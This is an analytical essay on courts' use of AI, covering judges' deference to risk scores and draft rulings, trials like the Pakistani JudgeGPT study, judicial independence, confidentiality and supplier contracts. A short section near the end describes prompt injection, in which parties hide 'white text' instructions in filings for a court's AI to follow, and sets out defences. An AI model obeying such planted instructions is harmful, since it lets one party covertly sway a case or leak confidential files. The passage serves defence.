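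A score also estimates only risk, and a judge choosing a sentence must weigh that alongside how serious the crime was and how much the defendant was to blame. Even on risk, the judge may have information that the tool lacks. A study of 62 judges found that some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges whose overrides made things worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a weak indicator of risk.

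Judges who ignore a score may still be deferring to someone else. In one early study, judges setting bail mentioned many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Where judges habitually do this, they weigh a score against the advice of someone who is in the courtroom and whom they will see again soon.

Some judges use risk scores mainly to justify what they already want to do. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews in four large criminal courts, describes judges under heavy caseloads and public scrutiny who cited scores selectively to support strict conditions. A court that measured deference only by counting how often its judges mentioned the score would therefore overestimate it.

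These findings are disappointing for people who hoped that risk scores would greatly reduce the number of people in jail. In the best-known simulation, an algorithm that made every release decision instead of judges could have cut crime by up to 25 percent, or the number of people jailed by up to 42 percent. But the simulation used a more advanced algorithm than most courts have, and it assumed that everyone followed it. A review of 22 studies of actual use found less imprisonment with risk tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

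Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review finds no sign in the available research that judges rely too heavily on the scores. They also find it reassuring that the scores' influence declined in Virginia. Their view seems fair for the tools studied, although an average can hide a few judges who follow every recommendation. Supporters of a ban like India's would do better to question the quality of the scores than judges' ability to resist them. But the review deliberately excludes tools that write documents, so its findings don't apply to draft rulings.

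### How a language model's decisions differ from a judge's

If judges deferred to a language model, the effect would depend on how its decisions differ from theirs. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compared the two by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 American federal judges and 91 law students.

The task was to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. An army chief had supported forces that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether a conviction required proof that he had directed his help specifically at the crimes. Posner and Saran varied two things. The defendant was either remorseful and later worked for reconciliation, or unrepentant and ridiculed the tribunal, which should not have affected the legal question. An earlier, non-binding decision by the same tribunal supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. The researchers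 ran each of the four versions 25 times.

GPT-4o followed the precedent more than the judges did, and how sympathetic the defendant was did not affect its decisions. The difference was greatest when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported his conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction all 25 times, while only 40 percent of the judges did. The 40 percent figure comes from only a handful of judges, because the 31 judges were split among four versions of the case. But the students also decided more like the model than like the judges, and tests with other models largely confirmed the result.

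However, GPT-4o was not simply applying the law, since it still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent supported reversal. Posner and Saran suspect it was biased towards confirming the lower court's decision. They had to give it summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment because the full texts were too long for it.

The experiment compares a model with judges who have not read the model's answer, but it shows which way deference would push them. Appeal judges who relied on such a model would probably follow precedent more strictly, give less weight to the individual defendant and uphold more convictions. Some people would welcome the first two changes, but Posner and Saran point out that whether they are improvements depends on a much older dispute about how judges should decide cases.

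The judges never mentioned sympathy in their written explanations, although it affected their decisions. A judge may be just as unaware of an AI suggestion's influence, or just as unlikely to mention it, in which case her written reasons would not show whether she deferred to it.

A model's answer may also depend on which side argues better. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision* (2026) tests how easily legal argument can sway 20 model set-ups acting as judges. If a drafting tool is easy to persuade, a party with an expensive lawyer could influence the judge through both the pleadings and the tool's draft.

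### A trial with 1,559 judges in Pakistan

The largest experiment in which judges actually used a language model took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built a chatbot called JudgeGPT (not to be confused with Ferrari and colleagues' paper of the same name), which searches Pakistani statutes and judgments before it answers. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups:

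- 1,197 judges got the chatbot and a course on how to use it.
- 180 judges got the chatbot and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges got only the general course.

The course on the chatbot had six evening lectures over three weeks, with practical assignments. It taught judges to check answers against the sources and warned them about invented citations. Judges who took it sent about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for judges who had access to the chatbot but took only the general course.

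The researchers then sorted the prompts by what the judge wanted. In nearly 60 percent, the judge asked for an explanation of the law, procedure or a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already settled the point and wanted help with the text. In the remaining fifth, judges handed over the substance by asking the chatbot which decision was right, or by having it supply the reasoning or write an order with little input from them.

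For a judge who took the chatbot course, a fifth of the prompts is roughly one a week over the first 40 weeks. The average judge in the trial decided 115 cases a month, so even if each of those prompts concerned a different case, they would affect only about 4 percent of her cases. But the records cover only this chatbot, and many judges were presumably using others as well, since more than half of those without access to it said they frequently used generative AI.

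The chatbot course led judges to ask fewer open-ended legal questions and to have the chatbot improve or summarise a text more often. They also seemed more likely to make the decision themselves and then have the chatbot carry it out. This is the best evidence so far that training can reduce delegation, although the judges had volunteered and may have been unusually willing to learn.

Mehmood and colleagues found no increase in appeals and no change in how judges wrote about women or religion. Neither result shows whether the chatbot's suggestions changed who won. Losing parties can't object to suggestions they never saw, and reversals by higher courts will take years to appear.

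The most direct test would give judges the same file with AI drafts that reach opposite results, but researchers don't seem to have run it yet. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with AI summaries, which measured how efficiently 206 law students worked. Students are a poor substitute for judges here, because the two groups decided the war crimes case so differently.

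### From a score to a draft

The research on risk scores still offers some lessons about drafts. Knowing that a judge has the legal power to reject a suggestion does little to predict how often she will use it. Some judges override the tool more than others, and the same judge may override it for one kind of defendant and not for another. Judges' use of a tool can also change over the years, so a three-month pilot may give the wrong impression. Agreement with a draft isn't evidence of deference without a comparison group, since a good draft will often reach the result the judge would have chosen anyway.

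I would be much more careful about applying the finding that judges often ignore the machine to drafting tools. Ignoring a score takes no effort, but a judge who rejects a draft has to write another, which may take the hours the tool was supposed to save. The Virginia judges who came to rely less on the scores were returning to a familiar routine, which may no longer exist for a judge whose court has adjusted its staffing to the software.

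A draft also covers the whole decision. A judge given a risk score has to work out what it means for the case, and can accept the score but still think that other considerations outweigh it. A draft from a tool like the one piloted in Los Angeles already includes a weighing of those considerations, with reasons in the style of a judgment. It also resembles the work of a law clerk, which judges are used to relying on.

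Judges probably defer most to an AI tool in unfamiliar cases, where they are also least able to spot its mistakes. Bail judges make the same kind of decision many times a week and have a firm sense of what they normally do. A judge who gets her first dispute about software licensing has no such habit, so she may form her first opinion from the tool's draft.

Errors in AI drafts are also harder to measure than errors in risk scores. Researchers could check the scores against later arrests, but no later event shows whether a contract dispute was decided correctly. If drafts led judges to wrong decisions, it could take much longer for anyone to notice.

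Some differences between drafts and scores suggest that drafts would influence judges less. A draft includes its reasoning, so the judge can find a bad step in it, which she can't do with a score from a secret formula. Lawyers can also challenge that reasoning on appeal if the judge keeps it in the judgment. On balance I still expect drafts to have more influence than scores, but a good experiment could prove me wrong.

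### A pull that does not average out

An invented example shows what moderate anchoring would do. A judge has read the file and is inclined to impose 24 months. The tool suggests 36, and she gives the suggestion 30 percent of the weight:

0.7 × 24 + 0.3 × 36 = 27.6 months

The judge has rejected the suggestion and chosen a sentence much closer to her own view, and she could honestly say that the decision was hers. The defendant still serves 3.6 months more than he would have without the tool.

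Without a tool, judges' personal leanings partly cancel out. Suppose that 400 judges would give this defendant anything from 12 to 36 months, with an average of 24. Some are too strict and others too lenient, but together they have no tendency in either direction. If all of them see the same suggestion and give it the same weight, the results change as follows:

| Judge's own inclination | After a suggestion of 36 months | After a suggestion of 12 months |
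|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 19.2 | 12.0 |
| 24 months | 27.6 | 20.4 |
| 36 months | 36.0 | 28.8 |

If the tool suggests 36 months, the average sentence rises from 24 months to 27.6. Adding more judges won't bring the average back down, because the tool moves all their sentences towards the same number. If 400 judges each sentence five such defendants a year, those 2,000 defendants will serve an extra 7,200 months in total, or 600 years.

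The sentences also become more alike, as the gap between the strictest and the most lenient judge shrinks from 24 to 16.8 months. A court that measured only consistency would call the tool a success. If the developers later retrained it on the new sentences, the higher sentencing level would look like normal practice.

The same arithmetic can work in a defendant's favour. If 24 months is too lenient or too harsh under the law, an accurate suggestion will move the average sentence closer to the right level. But the court has to know the suggestion is accurate, because judges' individual adjustments will correct only part of an error.

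Before using the tool in real cases, a court could estimate how much weight its judges give to a suggestion by giving them all the same mock file with a randomly assigned suggestion of 12 or 36 months. If the two groups averaged 20.4 and 27.6 months, the weight would be the difference of 7.2 months divided by the 24 months between the suggestions, or 30 percent. With 50 judges in each group, and a standard deviation of eight months in what they would have chosen unaided, a weight of 30 percent would be easy to detect, but the test would miss a weight of 10 percent more often than not.

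### Remedies for deference

The obvious remedy is for judges to form their own view before they see the AI's. Judge Rodriguez of Texas, who helped run the survey of federal judges, sometimes has AI draft a ruling in an area of law he knows well after he has decided the case, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026). Deciding first should weaken anchoring, but it protects less than writing the ruling first, because people often discover that an argument doesn't work when they try to write it down.

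In the war crimes experiment, three of the 31 judges voted to reverse the conviction but wrote reasons that supported upholding it. They had only an hour, so these may have been slips, but anyone reading the reasons could see that something was wrong. If the judges had entered "reverse" and let a language model write the reasons, the reasons would have matched the vote and hidden the mistake.

Even a judge who writes her own draft first can be misled when she then asks the AI for its opinion. Schlegel, a judge who writes about AI, warns in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking* that a tool tends to build an argument around any conclusion the prompt suggests. A judge who pastes in her draft and asks whether it is sound may get her own view back with better arguments. Schlegel also advises judges to start with issues whose answers they already know, so they can see when the tool goes wrong.

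Courts can also hide the recommendation. In Dane County, judges who didn't see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) made about as many errors as those who did. Deleting the final paragraph of a draft judgment isn't enough, because the judge can guess the result if the draft spends three pages on the builder's invoices and one sentence on the leaking roof. The selection of facts may also influence her more than the stated result. A tool that must not recommend a result should therefore list each side's points and evidence without weighing them.

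A less drastic option is to hide the recommendation until the judge has recorded a provisional result with a sentence or two of reasons. This takes a few minutes and, like writing first, leaves a record of her own view. It won't work if she enters anything just to see the recommendation, which is likely on a day with forty cases. I would still try this first for sentencing and sums of money, where anchoring is easiest to measure and a single number is quick to write down.

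The way a judge asks a model for counterarguments matters. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. GPT-4o mentioned the defendant's good deeds, dismissed them and upheld convictions even more often than before. A judge who asks a model to "consider the other side" may likewise get a paragraph that raises the objection only to reject it.

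Giving the model a definite role seems to work better. Posner and Saran also had GPT-4o read a legal essay in which five fictional judges disagree, and predict how each would decide the war crimes case. It mislabeled some of their philosophies but applied their views reasonably well. The judge in the builder's case could therefore ask for the best argument for the builder and then, in a new conversation, the best argument for the homeowner, without revealing her own view in either. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may respond better to a general request. Nobody has shown that reading such arguments makes judges less likely to defer to the model, and the arguments add to the text judges have to check.

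Recording overrides doesn't prevent deference, but it helps a court notice it if the court can compare the overrides with the tool's error rate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a court's tests found the wrong result in 5 percent of drafts, or about 50 in every 1,000. If the judges changed the result in only ten of 1,000 drafts, at least 40 wrong results probably went uncorrected, even if every change was justified. A high rate of overrides is not necessarily good either, as the pattern by race in Virginia shows, so the court should also look at which cases its judges change and in whose favour.

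Kentucky required reasons only from judges who departed from the default. A court could instead ask judges for a short reason in a random sample of cases, whether or not they agreed with the draft. Judges then couldn't avoid giving a reason by agreeing, and the court would learn why they accept drafts as well as why they reject them.

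## Protecting judicial independence and confidential material

A judge who resists a tool's suggestions still depends on the people who chose it, set it up and can see how she uses it. Any of them can influence her decisions without telling her how to rule, often without meaning to. Some may also be able to read the files she gives the tool, so a court buying a tool has to consider independence and confidentiality together.

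### When a ministry sets up the tool

Before a judge first opens a drafting tool, someone has decided which judgments it searches, how it orders the results, which headings its drafts contain and what instructions the model receives with every question. Suppose a justice ministry adds the seemingly harmless instruction "keep to established compensation levels". A judge who thinks those levels are too low will keep getting drafts that support them, and she may never see the instruction.

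The risk is greatest when the government is a party, as in tax and asylum cases. If the government wins most of its appeals, a database of only appeal judgments will leave out many of its defeats. The ministry may have chosen that database simply because it was cheaper.

Courts can protect judicial independence by having judges approve an AI tool's settings as well as the tool itself. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argues that the judiciary must be responsible for adopting any innovation that may affect judges' decisions. The *Regulation on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a draft for the staff of Ukraine's Supreme Court, would forbid tools that covertly filter, rank or selectively present legal arguments in ways that matter to a fair trial. Every search tool ranks its results, so the rule makes sense only if ranking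 no longer counts as covert once the court discloses how it works.

The judiciary needs its own technical staff to approve settings, and every change takes longer. Judges also take on some of the blame for the tool's faults. If they approved a database that lacks the leading case, they can't say the ministry chose it.

### When the supplier changes the model

A supplier can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name or appearance. Under the Ukrainian draft, a material change to the underlying model is a ground for reassessing the tool, and the court may restrict or suspend its use in the meantime. The court's register would also record the approved version where necessary. These rules may leave staff without the tool for a few weeks, or leave the court with an old version that lacks the latest security fixes.

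Repeating an accuracy test after a tool is updated may not reveal a change that matters for independence. Suppose a court runs 200 closed cases through the old and new versions of a tool that suggests results. The suggestion changes in 30 cases, 25 times in the claimant's favour and five times in the defendant's. Both versions might still match the judges' rulings equally often, because the new one corrects 15 old mismatches and introduces 15 new ones. But if the changes were random and equally likely to favour either side, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tests.

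An update that makes the model more agreeable for the supplier's other customers could unintentionally bias it towards claimants, because their documents come first in the file. The court should check for this bias before judges use the new version, since it would affect every judge with the tool.

### Records of how a judge works

An AI tool can record when a judge opened a file, how long she had a draft on the screen, what she changed and what she asked the tool. Courts need some of these records, for example to find out who uploaded a confidential document. But a court president can also use them to see which judge spends three hours on a draft that her colleagues sign in twenty minutes.

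The questions a judge asks an AI tool reveal even more. If she asks for the best argument for acquittal and later convicts, the log contains doubts she was entitled to keep to herself. A judge who expects others to read her questions will probably ask fewer of them, or only safe ones.

The Ukrainian draft would allow logs for purposes such as security, audits and investigating incidents, but not for assessing the productivity or behaviour of staff or judges. Employees would be told what the system records, how long the court keeps it and who has access. If employees refuse to use AI because of justified doubts and promptly tell a supervisor, the refusal alone could not lead to a bad assessment.

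Limits on logs make faults and misuse harder to investigate. A court that deletes all its logs after 90 days can't reconstruct what happened in a case that comes back from appeal a year later. It could keep the tool's version number and the original draft for longer, and delete the judge's questions early. Opening a judge's log could require the consent of a judge from another court.

Managers can work with totals, but totals give judges little privacy in a small court. If two judges share a courthouse, each can subtract her own figure from the total and learn the other's. The administration would have to combine small courts into groups of at least, say, ten judges.

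### Warnings about unusual rulings

A tool that compares cases can also flag rulings that depart from the usual outcome. If it flags everything outside the middle 90 percent of past results, it will flag about one ruling in ten, even if all of them are correct. A judge who issues 500 rulings a year would get about one warning a week. If her court president also receives the warnings, she has a ruling to explain about once a week, and the easiest way to avoid that is to decide cases as other judges do.

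The law would also change more slowly. If courts had awarded too little for leaking roofs for twenty years, the first judge to award more would trigger the warning, even if she had good reasons.

Such a warning does much less damage if only the judge sees it, after she has recorded her result, and nobody counts how many she gets. It could still catch a slip such as typing 63 months instead of 36. But the court would lose a valuable early sign that a judge was arbitrary or biased. Researchers found the racial pattern in Virginia's sentences only because they could compare many departures from the recommendations.

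The Ukrainian draft permits analysis of published decisions to make case law more consistent, but bans tools that profile judges, predict their decisions or evaluate them by their past rulings. A court could probably study whether its sentences as a whole differed by race, but it could not use AI to identify the judge responsible and would have to leave that to appeals and complaints.

### Cognitive independence

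A judge can also lose independence without outside interference, if she gradually stops forming her own view. Andrés Montalbán Losada, a judge in Murcia who uses AI every day, raises this concern in *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial*, a bulletin of the Spanish judges' association Juezas y Jueces para la Democracia (Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano, 2026). He fears that judges will still sign their rulings but slowly stop being the authors, because software will already have selected the sources and ranked the arguments.

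Sandra María Piñeiro Vilas argues that the classic idea of judicial independence is too narrow for this danger because it protects judges from pressure by other people, whereas an algorithm can influence a decision unnoticed through the information it selects. She adds "cognitive independence", which the bulletin's editorial defines as a judge's effective ability to form her own view, understand the reasons for a tool's recommendation and depart from it when the case requires. The word "effective" matters because Spanish judges already have the legal right to reject a draft, but they can't make much use of that right if they no longer know how to decide without one.

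An obvious reply to the objection that AI tools threaten judicial independence is that judges have always relied on help. Clerks draft their rulings, they learn the law from textbooks, and the ranking of database search results affects which precedents they see first. On this view, a judge who signs a model's draft can be as independent as one who signs a clerk's.

The reply works well against a strict reading of the first ability, which would require judges to form their views without help. Hardly any modern judge would be independent by that standard. A judge hearing an unfamiliar kind of building dispute will take much of her view from a textbook, and few judges could explain how their legal database ranks its results.

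A judge can usually rely more on a clerk's explanation of a draft than on a language model's. If a draft leaves out a homeowner's argument that the builder sued too late, the judge can ask her clerk why, and he may remember reading the argument and thinking it hopeless. A language model will also produce a reason if asked, but it may not be the real one. People invent explanations after the fact too, so the difference is one of degree, but a judge who has worked with a clerk for a year knows roughly when to believe him.

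AI drafts differ from older aids in who controls them and who can see them. A clerk answers to the judge and usually works for only one, so a clerk who favours landlords affects one courtroom. A popular textbook can influence every judge in the country, but lawyers on both sides can read it and argue that it is wrong. An AI tool may give hundreds of judges drafts with the same slant, and the parties normally never see them. Databases that rank results by a secret method have some of the same faults and also deserve closer scrutiny, but that doesn't excuse the faults in AI drafts.

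The reply still leaves room for a more modest idea of cognitive independence, under which judges may rely on help as long as they can check it and could still decide without it. Some traditional practice would also fail this test, since a judge who signs her clerk's drafts unread has no more cognitive independence than one who signs a model's drafts unread.

Courts would find it difficult to ensure that judges who use an AI tool still think for themselves, because testing them would be the kind of supervision that individual independence should prevent. A judge could instead test herself by deciding one case in ten without the tool and noticing whether this has become harder. As a hypothetical example, if the tool normally saves her 40 minutes per ruling and she issues 500 rulings a year, the 50 unaided rulings would take about 33 extra hours. A court that values this practice should allow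 for that time when setting her caseload.

### Who controls the tools in Spain, Italy and Cyprus

In Spain, the judicial council (Consejo General del Poder Judicial) audits the AI tools that the justice administrations supply, under its *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), in force since 30 January 2026. The council had already asked in October 2024 to become the supervisory authority under the EU AI Act for systems that affect the courts, so that no government agency would have that role. The government agreed in a draft law of March 2025, which would give the task to the council's data protection directorate.

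The separation is incomplete. Several administrations are developing tools that draft judgments, in some cases with help from the council's documentation centre, so the council may end up auditing software that its own staff helped to build. The audit clause also covers only tools from the administrations, not those the council supplies. An outside expert could audit the council's tools, but only if the council gave the expert access.

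The Instruction puts a heavy burden on individual judges. They may not use AI results that directly or indirectly "condition" their independence or freedom of judgment. A judge under such influence often doesn't notice it, so she can't comply with this rule as reliably as she could with a rule against uploading files. She can at least try to fulfil the duty to review every draft personally, completely and critically.

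The Instruction also requires tools to keep operations traceable and to make it impossible to reuse the data for other purposes. That should stop a court president from using the records to compare judges, although the text doesn't mention this use.

Italy gives the government more control. Its Law 132 of 2025 reserves to the judge every decision on the law, the facts, the evidence and the ruling. But the Ministry of Justice regulates the use of AI in organising court services and simplifying judicial work, and until the EU AI Act applies in full, it also authorises the tools that the ordinary courts try out or use. The judicial council has issued recommendations to judges on using AI, but these don't give it the power to audit AI tools, which Spain's council has. The law therefore protects the judge's decision better than it protects the steps leading up to it.

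Judges in Cyprus wrote their own rules on AI. The Supreme Constitutional Court and the Supreme Court issued a guide on 19 October 2026, according to SigmaLive's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη στα δικαστήρια* (2026). Much of the guide's advice resembles the English guidance, including the caution about legal research that judges can't check.

The Cypriot guide is binding, and breaching it may be a disciplinary offence, depending on the circumstances. Eight days after the guide, the news agency ΚΥΠΕ's report *Τροποποίηση κανονισμού Ανωτάτου Συνταγματικού Δικαστικού Συμβουλίου με αναφορά σε ΤΝ* (2026) described an amended judicial council regulation that refers to the guide and to possible misconduct by those who breach it. Discipline fits awkwardly with the guide's wording, which does "not recommend" using AI to decide cases, develop legal reasoning or assess evidence. A judge may reasonably wonder whether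 she can be punished for ignoring a recommendation. The threat of discipline may also make judges hide their mistakes. The Ukrainian draft tries to avoid this by counting a good-faith report in the employee's favour.

A guide for judges doesn't settle who controls the software. Kathimerini's *iJustice* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a deputy minister responsible for digital policy presented the Cypriot courts' new case-management platform. Representatives of the court service and the bar took part. If AI functions on such a platform begin to sort or summarise files, who approves the settings will matter more than the judges' guide.

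Spain's arrangement probably protects institutional independence best of the three, because the council that checks the tools can refuse what the government offers. How well this works will depend on whether the council has enough experts to audit them. Cyprus has the clearest consequences for judges who break the rules, but disciplining a judge can't correct a badly configured tool.

### Public and private systems

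The New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allows judges and staff to put confidential information only into private models, which it defines as models that the court system controls and that share no data with a public language model. Judges and staff may use only products on an approved list, and they must complete a training course before using any of them.

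The ban on uploads to public models covers every document filed in any court, including public documents, because a judge may later seal the record or a lawyer may have forgotten to black out a name. An upload would make the exposure permanent. Party names and docket numbers also count as confidential.

The approved list of October 2025 included Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which runs inside the court system's own Microsoft environment. More than 200 judges and employees completed a pilot of it, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *Advisory Committee on AI and the Courts Issues Inaugural Annual Report* (2026). The list also included the free version of ChatGPT, but paid subscriptions were forbidden. Paid business versions often have better confidentiality terms, but a judge who buys her own subscription agrees to a contract that the court's lawyers have never read. The terms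 also matter less because no confidential text may go into a public model.

Under the policy, approval means that a product is technically safe to use, not that it suits a particular task, and judges may forbid their staff to use it. General-purpose AI is unsuitable for legal research and writing, according to the policy, whether the model is public or private. The list of approved products gives their names and, for some, the model they used at the time. But a product can keep its name when its version changes, so a judge who checks the list can't be sure that she has the model the court examined.

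Removing the names from a case does not make it safe to enter into a public chatbot. A judge might ask about "a roof that collapsed during a wedding in a village hall in May", and anyone who read the local paper would recognize the case. The Ukrainian draft therefore prohibits entering combinations of non-public facts that identify a case or a person. Spain's ban on putting court data into outside tools is simpler to follow, because it applies whether or not the data identify anyone.

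### Storage, training and access

Guidance for judges in England and Wales describes public chatbots as remembering every question and making the information available for answers to other users. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025) repeated this description, then added an update after an AI expert questioned it. The update quoted the chatbot Claude's answer that the major services don't train on conversations by default or use one person's text to answer another, but noted that there was no way to check this without asking another chatbot. New York's policy contradicts Claude's answer on training, describing what people type into ChatGPT as further training material.

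The disagreement partly comes from treating several risks as one. A supplier may store a conversation, and its staff, a hacker or a foreign court might then get access to it. The supplier may also train a later model on the text. Neither means that the next user will see the judge's question, although the English guidance suggests this. But companies change their terms, and few judges will read each new version. The advice to treat anything typed into a public chatbot as published is therefore sensible, even though the explanation is too simple.

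Training a model on court files needs special caution because a court can't easily undo it. The supplier adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the model predicts the text of the files better. The model mostly picks up general patterns, but it can also memorise an unusual passage and reproduce it for somebody else. Deleting the file afterwards doesn't remove the passage from the model. If a court wants a tool to answer from its files, retrieval, in which the tool searches a collection of documents for each answer, is usually safer because the court can remove a sealed judgment from the collection the same day.

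Retrieval can expose confidential material inside the court, even when the system is private. The full version of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which New York listed as unavailable in October 2025, draws on users' emails, meetings and documents. If someone has saved a draft judgment in a folder that the whole courthouse can open, a clerk who might never have found it by browsing could get a summary of it by asking an innocent question. Before connecting such a tool, a court should check who can open which folders. In an old court system, this may take longer than installing the tool.

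The location of the servers matters too, and England's judges insist that case material stay in the country. But keeping data in the country doesn't always protect it from foreign demands. American law, for example, can oblige American companies to hand over data they store abroad. A court can avoid this by running a model on its own machines, which the Ukrainian draft calls a local system. It then has to pay for the hardware and the people to maintain it, and may have to accept a less capable model. That is probably too expensive for most small civil claims, but it may be worth the money for sealed family files or a case against a foreign state.

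### Hidden text in filings

The English guidance, like CEPEJ's, warns that parties may hide instructions to a court's AI in their filings, and calls them "white text". A language model can end up following these instructions because it receives its own instructions and the documents as one stream of text. Developers can train it to ignore commands inside a document, but they can't yet guarantee that it always will.

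Hidden text of this kind resembles a private letter to the judge. One side tries to influence the case, and the other can't reply because it doesn't know about it. Hidden text can also threaten confidentiality if an instruction in one file causes the tool to reveal text from another.

A court can use software to compare the text in each document with what appears on the page, and give the AI tool only the visible text. The tool should also have access only to the files the task requires, and no way to send anything outside the court. Then if an instruction planted in a document still reaches the tool, it can spoil a summary but do little else.

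The comparison will raise false alarms, because scanned documents often contain an invisible layer of text that makes them searchable, and some files include picture descriptions for blind readers. A clerk has to check what the software finds before anyone accuses a lawyer of manipulation. If the hidden text is meant for the court's software, the judge should tell both parties and work from the original document.

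### What to put in the contract

A court loses much of its bargaining power once its judges depend on a tool, so it should settle the terms before the pilot. Under the Ukrainian draft, the court should seek several of the terms below where possible, including the limits on training and storage. The others follow from the risks described above.

- The supplier may not use the court's material to train, test or improve any model. "Material" should include questions, answers and usage records, because a ban that covers only uploaded files leaves out the judge's own thoughts.
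- The contract names the countries where the supplier stores data and sets a date for deleting it, backups included. The supplier confirms each deletion in writing.
- The supplier announces a new model at least 60 days ahead and lets the court run both versions side by side. New functions stay off until the court approves them.
- The court can see and change every standing instruction and ranking setting. Nobody else may change them, including the ministry that pays.
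- Usage records belong to the judiciary. The supplier may not analyse them by judge or sell what it learns from them, which matters particularly if it also sells software to the lawyers who appear in those courts.
- The supplier reports any leak within 24 hours, and any demand for data by a government unless the law forbids it to do so.
- Experts chosen by the judiciary may test the tool and publish the results.
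- Subcontractors accept the same terms, since the company that sells the tool often rents the model from another.
- When the contract ends, the court gets its data back in a format that other software can read, and the service continues for six months while judges change over.

The 60 days, 24 hours and six months are suggestions, and a supplier will charge for some of these terms. A single courthouse may not get them, which is a good reason to negotiate through a judicial council or jointly with other courts. If the court has to give something up, a shorter notice period or a higher price is safer than a vague clause on training, because the court can't retrieve text once it has been used to train somebody else's model. If a supplier won't explain how it stores data or whether it trains on it, the Ukrainian draft would prohibit staff from using the tool for official work until the court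 finds out.

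## Objections from judges and lawyers, and what came of them

Few of the judges and lawyers who have objected to AI in the courts want to keep it out altogether. Most accept some uses and reject others, or ask for tests, training or money first. A court can meet such conditions by changing its plan, but when objectors refuse outright, it has to drop the plan or go ahead over their objection. Many of the objections come from fears for judicial independence, but objectors also raise concerns about skill, money, workload and what litigants are owed.

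### Los Angeles: criminal petitions and draft rulings

The Los Angeles Superior Court began testing Learned Hand, an AI drafting tool, in February 2026. Some of its judges first heard about the contract in March, at a lunch presentation by two leaders of the criminal branch. According to LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, the presenters said the tool could one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence on the grounds of racial bias. The software would draft a tentative decision on whether a prisoner's petition should proceed.

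One judge who was there, speaking anonymously, called the idea "outrageous" and feared that courts would get stuck on the software's first analysis. A second, also anonymous, said they would neither trust the tool with such a petition nor use it to summarise one. Elizabeth Lashley-Haynes, a deputy public defender who specialises in these cases, thought AI could not grasp the racial undertones of the words in dispute. The district attorney, Nathan Hochman, whose office opposes hers in court, was most worried about two other uses that the contract allows: motions to suppress evidence and motions for relief after a conviction. Their objections covered only certain kinds of case, and Hochman would accept AI for routine, repetitive work.

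The court's executive officer, David Slayton, and the company's founder, Shlomo Klapper, denied any plan to use the tool for Racial Justice Act petitions, as the objectors had feared. A court spokesperson then confirmed that the contract permits this use, though nobody had started. Slayton said the tool would stay in the civil division until the court's leaders were comfortable, but gave no criteria.

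Klapper accepts that his tool may be biased, but says that people can test it, unlike a judge. Researchers could indeed give a program the same petition hundreds of times and change only the defendant's race, whereas a judge would notice the repetition. But the company had not published its test results by May, so nobody outside the company could benefit from this advantage.

A separate argument, about draft rulings, took place in the Daily Journal, a Californian legal newspaper. In April Justice Arthur Gilbert accused the courts of outsourcing their judgment to "a digital oracle". Lawrence Riff, who supervises the court's civil division, replied in a letter, *No 'Horror' here* (Riff, 2026), that this was catastrophizing about a tool that "might, someday" help with first drafts of orders and opinions. He also quoted an assurance from Slayton that the court was exploring AI only for "administrative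 or research support", which doesn't describe drafting an opinion very well.

John Kralik, who retired after sixteen years as a judge of the same court, joined in at the end of August with *Keep humans on the bench* (Kralik, 2026), in which he recalls how a headline about the pilot drew him out of a quiet retirement. A week later, in *The thinking judge cannot be automated*, Kralik (2026) accepted that AI could help judges, provided that they themselves read the main pleadings and the evidence, assess the law and the witnesses' credibility, and write the essential parts of the decision.

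Riff (2026), in *Los Angeles Superior Court*, answered that the court agreed "100%" with the headline of Kralik's first article, and that humans would always make the decisions. This doesn't settle the matter, because Kralik requires judges to write the essential parts themselves. A judge who reads a draft, agrees with it and signs it has made the decision in Riff's sense without doing so.

### California's courts and its legislature

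*AI's impact in California courts* (Adams and Klein, 2026) describes a "full-blown governance dispute" between the state's judiciary and its legislature over AI. As part of that dispute, the courts objected to Assembly Bill 1018, which would have regulated automated systems that help make important decisions about people. In September 2025 the Judicial Council of California urged senators to vote no unless the bill exempted the courts and the developers of their tools (*Senate Floor Alert*, 2025).

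The council said it shared the aim of keeping humans in charge, but objected that compliance would cost $200 million to $300 million a year and that without risk scores defendants would spend longer in jail before trial. It also pointed out that other laws already require courts to use some of these tools, including one that scores sex offenders and one that lets low-income drivers reduce their traffic fines online. The cost estimate comes from an opponent of the bill, but the complaint about conflicting duties seems fair.

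The second bill, SB 574, mainly regulates lawyers. Its author, Senator Tom Umberg, wanted the courts to be "transparent as to how AI is implemented", according to the Daily Journal's *AI ethics bill for courts moves ahead in Assembly committee* (2026). On 22 June 2026 he amended it to require judges to disclose whether they, or anyone who helped research or draft a ruling, had relied on generative AI.

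The duty lasted little more than a week. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, lists an agreed amendment that replaced it with a requirement that the Judicial Council revisit its own standard on judges' use of AI every two years. Under that standard, judges need only consider disclosure, and only for content they provide to the public. The bill became law on 30 September, and CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) shows that the final text requires the council to revisit the standard publicly but doesn't require judges to disclose anything.

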